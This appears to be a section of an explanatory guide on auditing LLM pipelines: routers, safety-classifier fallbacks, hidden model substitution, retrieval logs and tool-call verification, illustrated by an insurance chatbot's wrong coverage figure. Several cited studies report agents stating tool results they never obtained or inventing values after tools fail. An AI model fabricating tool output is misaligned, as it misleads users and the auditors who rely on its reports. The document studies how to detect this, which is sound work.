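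**LLMRank** (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) also uses readable features, including difficulty, ambiguity, the type of task and the knowledge it requires. It combines them with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The embedding may affect the choice in ways the readable features don't capture, so those features explain the choice less completely than Routesplain's labels do.

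LLMRank predicts a utility for each model and picks the highest:

utility = quality − λ × cost

Here λ sets how much weight the company gives to cost. Agrawal and Gupta tested the router on 5,193 questions with 11 models from the GPT-4 era. With λ at zero, it reached an average quality of 0.843 for $5.78, compared with 0.812 for $17.24 when GPT-4 answered every question. At a setting that balanced quality and cost, it scored 0.794 for $1.41.

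Because the router learns the combined utility directly, its score combines expected quality and cost. Suppose the large model has an expected quality of 0.90 and a cost penalty of 0.35, while the small model has 0.70 and 0.05. Their utilities are 0.55 and 0.65. An auditor who sees only those totals might think the small model had the higher expected quality, when it scored higher because it was cheaper. Logging λ and each model's cost lets the auditor separate quality from cost.

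**ACAR** has the simplest rule. Kumaresan (2026), in *ACAR*, has a fast model answer the same question three times and counts the distinct answers:

σ = (number of distinct answers − 1) / 2

If all three agree, σ is 0 and the system uses that answer. If two agree, σ is 0.5 and two models run. If all three differ, σ is 1 and three models run. The decision trace records the task, σ, the route, the final answer, the time and the cost. The system does not allow later changes to the trace. Other records hold the model names, the random seed and a fingerprint of the prompt template.

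This trace can still mislead an auditor. On a set of programming tasks, ACAR sent 96% of questions to all three models, partly because it counted differently written programs as different answers even when they did the same thing. A logged σ of 1 would be accurate as a count but would not show that the task was hard, and an auditor would need to see the three answers to notice this. A σ of 0 can also mislead, because a model can give the same wrong answer three times. If the small model had read the outdated policy three times and written $10,000 each time, σ would have been 0.

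ACAR also saved only 30 cents compared with running all three models on every task ($20.34 versus $20.64), and its accuracy on the 1,510 tasks was eight percentage points lower (55.6% versus 63.6%). Its trace is still a good template for record-keeping, but these results are weak evidence for its routing rule.

### When nearly everything goes to one model

A router can score every question and still send nearly all of them to one model. Agrawal and Gupta say that routers that ignore cost often do this with a strong model. A badly set threshold can instead send too many questions to the weak model. For the three routers with median scores between 0.20 and 0.25, a threshold of 0.50 would send it more than half of the MMLU questions, and perhaps nearly all of them.

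An auditor should look at a month of decisions as well as the one under review. If the insurer's router sent 99% of questions to the small model, the burst-pipe question was handled like almost every other question. In that case, it is more useful to ask why the company chose a threshold of 0.50 than to ask about this one decision.

### Running the model that was not chosen

To find out whether the choice affected the answer, the company has to run the large model.

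The simplest test is to give the large model the small model's saved input, including the five passages and the word "Standard", and have the editing model edit the new draft as before. Since a model's output can vary from run to run, the company should repeat this perhaps 20 times with each model. If the final figure is $10,000 in 19 of the small model's runs and 18 of the large model's, the choice of model probably made little difference to the figure. If it is $10,000 in only four of the large model's runs, the choice made a big difference.

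That test keeps the passages fixed, which could hide part of the router's effect. Suppose the company's software gives the large model ten passages instead of five. Choosing the large model would then have added the current policy, which ranked seventh. To find out what would have happened if the router had chosen differently, the company should change the route and let every later step run normally. Further tests are needed to determine how much the router and retrieval each contributed to the error.

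There is no obvious substitute for running the alternatives. Kumaresan tried to estimate each model's contribution from signals in the existing outputs, such as how closely its response resembled the final answer, but these estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effect of leaving each model out. But running the alternatives for a single complaint needn't be expensive. In the ACAR tests, using all three models cost about 1.4 cents per task.

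The same method can test whether the scores are accurate. The company could take 200 past questions that scored close to 0.41, run both models on each and have people judge the answers. If the scores are accurate, the large model should win about 82 times, with a standard deviation of about 7. If it wins 130 times, the router's scores for these questions are much too low.

### Whether the router had anything to gain

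Sometimes no router could do much better than a single model. *Routeability Before Routing* (Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues, 2026) presents the Routeability Audit Protocol, which checks whether a set of models gives a router anything to gain. It measures the headroom, which is the difference in score between the model with the best average and an imaginary router that always picks the best model for each question.

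Lu and colleagues compared routers with single models, using 66 models and four benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the best single model scored 0.803 and the perfect router 0.996. The real router they tested scored about 2.4 percentage points below the best single model, even though the perfect router's score suggested much room for improvement. The real router also did worse than the best single model on two other benchmarks. It did better only on Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and that advantage was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses.

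Ties help explain this. On the median GPQA question, 55% of the models shared the top score, and only 1.1% of questions had a single best model. Asking whether the router picked "the best model" makes little sense when 36 models tie for the top score. Lu and colleagues instead measure regret, the best score any model achieved on a question minus the chosen model's score.

An insurer with two models could run both on 500 past questions with known answers and get results like these:

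| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Small model right** | 380 | 20 |
| **Small model wrong** | 60 | 40 |

The large model alone gets 440 questions right, and a perfect router would get 460, a gain of four percentage points. But the insurer probably uses a router to save money, so the 60 questions that only the large model got right matter more, because customers who ask them could get a wrong answer if the router picks a cheaper model.

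The protocol can be used only after all the models have answered the questions, and its results apply only to that set of models. Removing all of one provider's models sometimes changed the verdict on two of the four benchmarks, so the insurer would need to repeat the test after replacing either model.

If the large model also answers $10,000 when the company runs it on the burst-pipe question, that question belongs in this table with the 40 that both models got wrong. The router's regret is then zero, because the large model would have given the same wrong answer at a higher cost.

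## Checking which model actually answered

The router's score explains why the company's software requested the small model, but neither the score nor the model name in the request shows that the small model wrote the draft. A provider can answer with another model, change the instructions the model receives, or run the requested model on a badly configured server.

The responding model recorded in a trace is the provider's own report, but it is better evidence than the model's answer when asked what it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four open-weight models questions such as "Who are you?" 500 times each. The answers gave only the model's family and developer, and direct questions about size or compression succeeded less than 5% of the time. When the researchers told models from other companies that they were Meta's LLaMA, their answers usually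 agreed.

### Anthropic's fallback fields

Anthropic documents in detail how its API reports a change of model. When a safety classifier declines a request, the API returns a successful response with the `stop_reason` field set to `refusal`, so monitoring that counts errors misses the refusal. If the developer has switched on fallback, the API tries another model and returns its answer in the same response. According to Anthropic, three parts of that response matter for working out what happened.

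The top-level `model` field names the model that produced the returned message. After a fallback, this is the second model, so the field alone doesn't show that the software first requested a different one.

The fallback block appears in the message content, between one model's output and the next's. Its `from` field names the model that declined, and its `to` field names the model that took over. The `trigger` field gives the reason, including a category such as `cyber` or `bio`. The category can be null if the refusal fits none of the named areas. Only a safety refusal produces this block. If the requested model is overloaded, the API returns an error instead. If the company's own code then calls another model, the second response contains no sign of the first attempt.

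The `usage.iterations` list has one entry for each attempt. A model that declined gets a `message` entry, and the fallback model that served the request gets a `fallback_message` entry. If every model declines, the last one still gets a `fallback_message` entry, so an auditor should check `stop_reason` before concluding that a fallback model answered. The list also matters when an auditor compares token counts with saved text. In Anthropic's example, the declined attempt has 535 input tokens and the successful one has 412, but the response's main token count includes only the 412.

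UK AISI says that the API doesn't report the refusal category when a fallback model serves the request, but Anthropic's documentation shows the category in the `trigger` field. An auditor who finds no category in a log from Inspect, UK AISI's testing tool, should look for the raw response before concluding that the API returned none.

Saving each response as it arrives is also important. Anthropic offers client software that handles fallback on the developer's side and adds the same blocks, but removes them from the conversation history it sends with later requests, so an auditor who has only those requests won't find the blocks.

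When the API streams an answer, sending it piece by piece, the opening event, `message_start`, can name the wrong model. If the classifier declines before any output, the API waits and names the fallback model. If the classifier declines partway through, the event has already named the requested model. The fallback model then receives the visible text written so far, but not the first model's reasoning, and continues from there, so a single answer can contain text from both models. In that case, tracing software that copies the name from `message_start` will record the wrong serving model. The correct name is in the fallback block and in the usage record at the end of the stream.

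### Sticky routing and the editing model

After a conversation falls back to another model, Anthropic's API records which model served it and sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model. This avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would probably decline again. The API keeps this record for about an hour, stored with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the conversation so far, but it may still try the requested model again at any time.

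Suppose the insurance company asks Claude Fable 5 to edit every draft and includes the whole conversation in the request. Twenty minutes before asking about the burst pipe, the customer had asked how somebody could hack the smart valve on their water supply. The classifier declined that editing request, and Claude Opus 4.8 edited the draft instead. The API's responses to the two editing requests would differ like this:

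| Part of the response | Smart-valve question | Burst-pipe question |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | claude-opus-4-8 | claude-opus-4-8 |
| Fallback block | From claude-fable-5 to claude-opus-4-8, category `cyber` | None |
| `usage.iterations` | `message` for claude-fable-5, then `fallback_message` for claude-opus-4-8 | Only `fallback_message` for claude-opus-4-8 |

The burst-pipe response has no fallback block because no model declined that request. An auditor can still recognise sticky routing because there is a `fallback_message` entry but no `message` entry for Fable 5. The reason for the switch is in the response to the smart-valve question, which is in another trace because each customer request starts a new one. The company therefore needs to link a conversation's traces and keep the earlier ones. Otherwise, an auditor will be able to tell from span 07 that Opus 4.8 did the editing, but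 not why.

The switch to Opus 4.8, which the company hadn't requested, doesn't explain the incorrect $10,000 figure. The draft saved in span 06 already said that the policy pays up to $10,000, and it contained no warning for the editing model to remove. Opus 4.8 made the wording friendlier and left the figure alone. Fable 5 would have had no way to learn the current limit either, because the editing request included no policy passages. At most, it might have suggested checking the figure.

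### Test scores that combine two models

Fallbacks can also distort measurements of a model's ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in the firm's Intelligence Index. The firm included those answers, so the model's reported score reflects both models.

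Another firm, Vals AI, published scores calculated in two ways. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback answers included and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The gap of 37.6 percentage points is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5's classifiers declined them. Neither score shows how well Fable 5 would have done on those questions. The method hardly affected the firm's overall index (75.14% versus 74.92%), because the refusals were concentrated in a few subjects.

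Some evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which automatically switches to Opus 4.8 when a task triggers the safeguards. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event instead of in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% when Opus 4.8 took over. The tasks that triggered the safeguards may have been harder, so switching may not have caused all of the five-point difference.

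### GPT-5.2 in the Codex logs

After a switch, Anthropic's apps show users a notice and label the response with the name of the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. OpenAI introduced a similar safeguard in its coding tool Codex before such notices were available in every version.

On 12 February 2026, a subscriber who had requested GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that it had become slower and felt different. They turned on detailed logging and found the name `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in a completed response, as they reported in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News. This is one user's account, but it fits OpenAI's explanation in *Cyber Safety* that automated classifiers look for signs of suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in that area.

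OpenAI also said it planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. Under an account-level check, a harmless request could go to GPT-5.2 because of something the user had done earlier. An auditor who read only that request would find nothing to explain the switch.

### When the name is right but the service has changed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with a 319-page system card describing its safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage about requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. Possible methods included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, and adding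 small trained changes to its weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

No other model took over, so responses to these requests would presumably have correctly identified Fable 5 as the model and contained no fallback block. A customer who saved every field could therefore still have had no record of the intervention.

Goldman (2026) reported on 10 June, in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that researchers and developers objected within hours and that Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time, while an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner. Under the new policy, flagged requests would visibly fall back to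 Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. Customers could then record when a request was flagged, which previously only Anthropic could have done.

A configuration error can also weaken answers without changing the model's name. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes how some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can read at once). The error began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

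About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many misrouted messages, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. A customer's record could correctly list Sonnet 4 for all of these requests. To find the fault, an auditor would need to know which group of servers handled each request and how Anthropic had configured those servers.

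Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A small test could also have missed it, because with 0.8% of requests misrouted, a sample of 200 would include fewer than two misrouted requests on average. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine.

Changes to a product's instructions can have similar effects. InfoQ (2026) reports that on 16 April 2026, Anthropic added length limits to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each request. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April. An auditor should therefore record the product's version and the date of the answer along with the model's name.

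### Testing a service from outside

Many companies buy access to models through a gateway, a service that passes requests to several model providers. A gateway can put any model name in a response, so researchers have developed tests that rely on the text instead of the name.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise 24 models from their answers to 55 test questions. The classifiers used features such as correctness, length and the number of reasoning steps. Their average F1 score on official APIs was 0.968, where 1 means no missed or false identifications. The researchers then tested ten commercial gateways. The classifiers labelled 97% of responses from the official GPT-5 service as GPT-5, but the share on gateways that offered the model ranged from 13% to 97%. A low share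 suggests that another model may be answering, though a gateway could also lower it by changing the model's settings.

Some APIs return a `system_fingerprint`, a code that typically changes when the provider replaces the underlying model. In long test conversations with GPT-4o, Lin and colleagues saw one fingerprint from the official service and four from one gateway. The code is easy to save, but it doesn't identify the new model.

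In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to models where the official services aren't available. They tested 24 endpoints, or individual model services, from three resellers. Eleven failed LLMmap, a test that compares answers to selected questions with those of known models. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

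The researchers measured error rates on six endpoints they set up themselves. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. Model equality testing, which checks whether two sets of outputs could come from the same distribution, wrongly flagged honest endpoints 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67% of substitutions.

How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on how common substitution is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 endpoints secretly use another model. At these error rates, LLMmap would flag 9 or 10 of them, along with about 30 endpoints that use the advertised model, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. If half the endpoints used another model, about 97% of the flags would be correct. An insurer that buys directly from a major provider is probably closer to the first case.

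Passing the test doesn't guarantee the same quality either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, but its accuracy there on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% on the official service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model could reason.

Quantisation, which means storing a model's weights less precisely to save memory, is harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell quantised models from the originals, but the classifiers' accuracy was close to 50%, no better than chance. Model equality testing could detect some quantised models when they produced all the outputs, but it also did no better than chance when they produced only 20% of them.

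Two tests from 2026 are designed for providers that substitute another model on only some requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask the service for random numbers or strings, because each model has its own habits when it tries to be random. They count the responses that would be unusual for the claimed model and estimate:

share of requests substituted = (f − a) / (q − a)

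Here f is the share of the suspect service's responses that are unusual, and a and q are the same shares for a trusted service and the substitute. If f is 23%, a is 5% and q is 65%, the estimate is (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05), or 30%. The calculation works only if the auditor has identified and sampled the substitute. The auditor also needs a trusted service to compare with, which may no longer exist if the provider has retired the model.

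When 30% of requests went to another model, the test detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. Those figures exclude pairs of models that were too similar for the test to separate. The test also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because of differences in quantisation and low-level software. So a flag can mean that a provider runs the right model in a different way.

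Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to allow for such honest differences. They run the claimed model locally and measure the surprise of each token in a response, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. They then score the whole response:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A provider's settings tend to shift the scores of all its responses together, whereas a substitute model adds a few extreme scores. The test therefore first adjusts the assumed temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, until the scores centre on zero. It then counts the responses with z above 3. In one set-up, more than 7 such responses out of 200 would trigger a flag.

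Across 26 endpoints that served the advertised model, the test's highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the test never detected the substitute, which was the previous release of the same model. The test requires the model's weights, so an outside auditor cannot use it on closed models such as Claude. Even with the weights, sampling 200 ordinary requests would be very unlikely to reveal an intervention like the one Anthropic planned for 0.03% of traffic.

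These tests only show how a service behaves while it is being tested. A test showing that a substitute answers 10% of requests doesn't identify which model wrote last month's burst-pipe draft. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can check saved text. A model's word choices are partly random, and the randomness comes from a number called a seed. An auditor who has the weights, the settings, the exact input and the seed can recompute which token the model should have chosen at each point. Hardware differences prevent perfect agreement, but over 98% of tokens matched.

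The test measures how far the saved tokens are from the recomputed choices. With 300 tokens, it could distinguish a model quantised to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. It sometimes missed the smallest changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, when the honest runs used several types of hardware. If the insurer's small model has open weights and the company saved the seed, an auditor could run the test on the draft, although a two-sentence draft might be too short for a clear result.

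### Attested hardware

Specialised hardware can provide signed evidence of what ran. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. When software starts there, the hardware computes a hash of it and signs the result, a process called attestation. The auditor compares this hash with the one they expect. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a check for current Nvidia chips that combines a signed report from the main processor with one from the graphics processor.

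A hash of the software doesn't necessarily identify the model, because the software may load the weights afterwards. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) presents a design that also hashes the weights at startup and, for each answer, signs a statement that ties the weights to the system prompt, the input and the output. If the small model's provider had used this design and the company had kept the statement, an auditor could check which model wrote the burst-pipe draft without a statistical test.

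The slowdown appears manageable. In tests by Cai and colleagues, a small Llama model with this protection produced about 15% fewer tokens per second when handling one request at a time, but only 3% fewer when handling 64 at once. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Adoption is a bigger obstacle, because providers have to offer attestation, publish the expected hashes and use software that outsiders can inspect.

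Attestation identifies code but doesn't show that the code is harmless, as Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*. The hash is useful only if the auditor can connect it to source code that somebody has reviewed. Trusted execution environments mainly protect against attacks by other software, and someone with physical access to the machine may be able to get around them.

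An auditor also needs to know which part of the system the attestation covers. Xie and colleagues built an attested gateway whose customers can verify that it passed requests and answers on unchanged. They assume that the model provider is honest, so their design doesn't establish which model the provider ran. Attesting the model alone could miss a fault like the 2025 misrouting, because the weights on the wrong servers might still have matched the expected hash. To catch such a fault, the signed statement would also have to cover the server's configuration, and somebody would have to compare it with the one Anthropic intended.

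## Recording what retrieval and tools returned, and checking that it happened

An auditor who knows which model wrote the burst-pipe draft still needs to know what the model read. Besides the customer's question, its input contained five passages from the search and the word "Standard" from the plan lookup. The passages are hard to check because a search leaves out far more text than it returns. A model can also report a tool's result when the tool never ran, which makes the lookup hard to check too.

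### Following one query

If the assistant rewrites questions before searching, as chATLAS does, the company should save the customer's own words, the rewritten query, the earlier messages that the rewriting model read, and the version of that model and its instructions. If the model changes "burst pipe" to "flood damage", the system can find the wrong policy even when every later step works perfectly.

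A search by meaning converts the query into an embedding and looks for passages with similar embeddings. The comparison works only if the same embedding model produced both. If engineers switch to a new model but re-embed only some of the documents, the rest can get almost random scores without causing an error. The company should therefore record the embedding model's version for both the query and the indexed passages.

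It should also record the version of the index, the searchable copy of the documents, to identify what the index contained at a given moment. OpenTelemetry's retrieval span has a field for the data source but none for its version. The document identifiers defined in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, such as `doc_123`, can't replace a version, because they lead an auditor only to the document's current text, which somebody may have edited since. OpenTelemetry defines the span's `top_k` field as a sampling setting rather than the number of passages kept, so the insurer needs its own field for the cutoff of five.

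A permission filter removes passages that the customer isn't allowed to see, such as internal claims guidance. If the filter runs inside the search, those passages never get a rank, so the log needs to include the filter's rule and the customer's permissions at the time of the search. If the filter runs after the search, the software can also list the passages the filter removed.

Many systems then use a reranker, a model that reads the query alongside each passage and reorders the passages. The log should contain both orders, the scores and the reranker's version. Otherwise, an auditor can't tell whether the search or the reranker ranked a passage low.

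The insurer has no reranker. If it merges a ranking by meaning and a ranking by keyword with the chATLAS formula, a passage scores 1/(60 + rank) for each list that contains it. The log of the burst-pipe search might then look like this:

| Final rank | Passage | Rank by meaning | Rank by keyword | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outdated policy, $10,000 limit | 1 | 1 | 0.0328 | Kept |
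| 2–4 | Three other passages | | | | Kept |
| 5 | Advice on frozen pipes | 30 | 20 | 0.0236 | Kept |
| 6 | List of approved plumbers | 45 | 38 | 0.0197 | Dropped |
| 7 | Current policy, $5,000 limit | 2 | Not found | 0.0161 | Dropped |

The current policy ranked second in the search by meaning. The keyword search missed it because it uses the phrase "sudden discharge of water" and never mentions a burst pipe. If it had ranked second in both lists, it would have scored 0.0323 and reached the small model. An engineer can see from this log that the keyword search needs some insurance vocabulary. Raising the cutoff to seven would fix only this case, because other policies with similar wording might still rank eighth.

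If the company had recorded only the five passages it kept, an auditor couldn't tell whether the current policy was missing because it ranked too low, a permission filter removed it, or nobody had indexed it.

The last thing to save is the exact text that reached the model, which can differ from the text the search matched. chATLAS passes on the longer text around each match, while other software shortens passages to save space. For example, the outdated policy might have a notice on its first page that it is no longer in force, while the burst-pipe passage comes from page 12. If the saved input contains only the text from page 12, the small model received nothing from that document showing that the policy was out of date.

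Some commercial search services can supply part of this record. In Azure AI Search, for example, a language model can split a complex question into several subqueries. The service runs them simultaneously, then reranks and merges the results. According to Microsoft, it returns an activity log with the text of each subquery, the number of hits, the filters applied and the timings. A hit count wouldn't explain the missing $5,000 passage, though, because it doesn't identify which passages the service returned or dropped. The activity log and source references are optional, according to Microsoft's overview, so an auditor should ask whether the company requested them.

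### Why searching again may return something else

An auditor without this log may want to rerun the query, but by then the company has probably tried to fix the problem. If it deleted the outdated policy on the day of the complaint, a new search will return no passage containing $10,000, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the small model invented the figure.

Results can also change when nobody has edited either policy. Many keyword searches give more weight to rare words, so adding 500 documents about burst pipes makes "burst" and "pipes" count for less. Large indexes often use approximate search, which compares the query with only some of the passages and may miss a close match after the index is rebuilt. The customer's permissions may also have changed.

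A model that writes the search query can also word it differently when the question is run again. In Microsoft's service, the model that plans the subqueries receives the conversation history as well as the question. An auditor who submits only the question about the burst pipe may therefore get different subqueries, even if the index hasn't changed.

Saving the passages themselves is the safest protection. Alternatively, the company can keep old versions of the index and record a hash of each passage with every run. An auditor can then check whether a passage in the old index is the one the small model received. The hash alone is not enough, because nobody can recover the text from it.

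### Retrieved, included, cited and used

People often say that an answer "came from" a document, which can mean four different things:

| Term | Meaning | Evidence needed | In the burst-pipe run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The search returned the passage | The ranked list before the cut | Both policies |
| Included | The passage was in the model's input | The saved input | The outdated policy |
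| Cited | The answer names the passage as a source | The answer | The outdated policy, if the assistant added a link to it |
| Used | The passage affected the answer | A test that changes the passage and runs the model again | Unknown |

A model can cite a document it never received, such as one it remembers from training. The auditor can catch this by checking every citation against the list of included passages.

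Some systems record citations in enough detail for software to check them. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attach a record to each sentence of its answer. The record identifies the supporting tool call, the relevant part of the result, and whether the sentence quotes it, condenses it or draws an inference from it. A verifier then checks that the call took place, the source text is authentic and the stated relationship is reasonable. The best version scored 93.6% for traceability on the team's benchmark, so even a model trained for this task makes some mistakes.

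Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actions with Receipts* that someone can pass such checks by combining a valid citation with a valid log from a different run. Their receipts tie a claim to the steps that produced it, the exact span of source text, the version of the source and the access conditions at the time. For the insurer, this would prevent anyone from attaching today's policy to last month's answer.

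None of these records establishes use. Wang and colleagues treat the path from an included passage to a claim as only a candidate link.

### Results from tools that never ran

To use a tool, a model normally writes a request, and other software runs the tool and returns the result. If that process breaks down, the model may write a plausible result itself.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) studied 33,583 traces from 13 agents that used simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. Most of these tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so a program could compute what the correct call would have returned. The program checked which tools ran, with which arguments, what they changed, and whether the values in the answer matched the correct data.

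The share of runs in which an agent reported a tool result without running any tool ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3, a small open-weight model. These figures are lower bounds, because the detection rule missed roughly a third of the cases that a language model judge identified.

Most of the agents used models that are now old, and the missing tool calls were partly caused by the software around them. In 462 of 469 runs without a tool call, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same response. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its own built-in tool-calling method.

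The finding matters for audits even if current models do this less often, because the answers looked convincing. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% on a simple test that looked for words from a reference text, but only 5.6% when Gurram's program checked its tool calls. Three human annotators also judged 100 answers against descriptions of the tasks, and their majority verdict differed from the program's in 18 cases. The tool data supported the program in 16 of these and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

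An auditor should check that every tool result in an answer has a matching tool span. For the burst-pipe answer, span 05 is evidence that the plan lookup ran.

### One wrong argument

A tool can also run correctly on the wrong input. Gurram tested this by intercepting an agent's first tool call and replacing one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent then received the weather for Manchester and continued the task. Each task ran once with the change and once without it, giving 1,085 pairs of runs across seven models.

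The change raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. The damage was greatest when the altered call ran without an error. Of the 277 tasks in this group that agents had solved without the change, they got 186 (67.1%) wrong with it. It was rare for agents to notice the problem and repeat the call. Gurram selected this group by how the altered runs turned out, so the 67.1% is not a clean estimate of the change's effect.

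Three language models acting as judges almost missed the effect. They compared each answer with a description of the task and didn't check the tool data. By majority vote, they put the increase at only 2.5 points, mainly because they marked about two-thirds of the answers wrong whether or not Gurram had altered the call. An answer about the wrong city can still contain many of the expected words, and the word-matching test rated the altered runs 3.2 points better.

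The experiment also shows why a log needs to record both the arguments the model generated and the arguments the tool ran with. In 152 of the 286 answers that went from right to wrong, the model generated the right arguments but the tool ran with different ones. A log with only the model's arguments would have hidden this. An auditor can compare the arguments in the model's saved output with those in the tool span if the company switched on content capture for both.

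In the insurance run, the argument is a customer number. A wrong digit could return another customer's plan without raising an error. The auditor should compare the number in the model's request, in span 05 and on the customer's account, then check which plan the customer had that day. All three numbers match, and the customer did have the Standard plan.

### Tools that report success but return nothing useful

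Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool that always returned unusable data. With a typical business prompt, the model gave a dishonest answer in 14.1% of 688 cases, nearly always by stating a value that the data didn't support. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% when it reported `status: ok` with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value.

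A log that records only whether each call succeeded would miss the most dangerous cases. The company should save the full result of every call, including failed ones. It can also ask the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `FAILED` before it answers. This instruction cut dishonest answers to 0.87%, and the model's flag was accurate at least 99.7% of the time. The flag is useful to log, but the tool's result is better evidence because the flag is only the model's report.

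Newer models have similar problems. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduced tool faults into 2,100 runs with four agents. DeepSeek-V4 confidently gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 5.5% of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B in 25.9%. The type of fault mattered more than the model. The rate of such answers averaged 38.3% when a tool returned incomplete data that looked complete, compared with 15.3% when the system denied access to a file.

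In one example, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Checking the agent's arithmetic against the saved tool result would reveal no mistake, because the rows it received add up to $32,000. To find the error, an auditor would need to know how many rows the full table contained.

### Comparing the agent's record with the machine's

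The software that runs the assistant also produces span 05, so a fault there could affect both the lookup and its record. The operating system can provide a second record because it starts programs and handles their access to files and the network. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) presents a tool that combines the two records while keeping them distinguishable.

ExecWeave collects evidence through four channels:

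- the agent software, which reports events such as tool calls and messages
- the gateway, which passes requests to models
- the software that runs the model
- the operating system, which provides information about programs, files and network connections

A run may not have all four. ExecWeave keeps the original records and builds a graph from them, noting the source of each link and whether it was inferred. It also counts events separately from reports of events. If two loggers report the same plan lookup with the same identifier, the graph can show one lookup with two pieces of evidence.

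The hardest part is connecting a command in the agent's log with a process, which is a running program. Suppose the plan lookup starts a small program on the insurer's server. ExecWeave searches for processes that started after the agent issued the command. It stops after three seconds by default, or earlier if the tool call finishes or the agent issues another command. A process is a candidate if its program name or its arguments match. The rule is then:

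link = the matching process, if there is exactly one candidate; otherwise no link

ExecWeave labels the link as inferred and non-causal. It also gives the link a score between 0.80 and 0.95, but the score is not a probability, and ExecWeave does not use it to choose between candidates.

If a lookup for another customer starts within the same window, two processes match and ExecWeave leaves the command unlinked. Wong and Chen prefer this to a guess, because a wrong link could attribute one agent's actions to another. In their controlled tests, a version that always chose the nearest process made false links when several processes matched.

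The rule can still fail when evidence is missing. If ExecWeave doesn't observe the correct process, the other customer's lookup may be the only candidate left, in which case ExecWeave will link the command to it. Wong and Chen produced this kind of error by removing the correct process from the data and leaving one similar process. A single candidate is therefore good evidence only if the observation was nearly complete.

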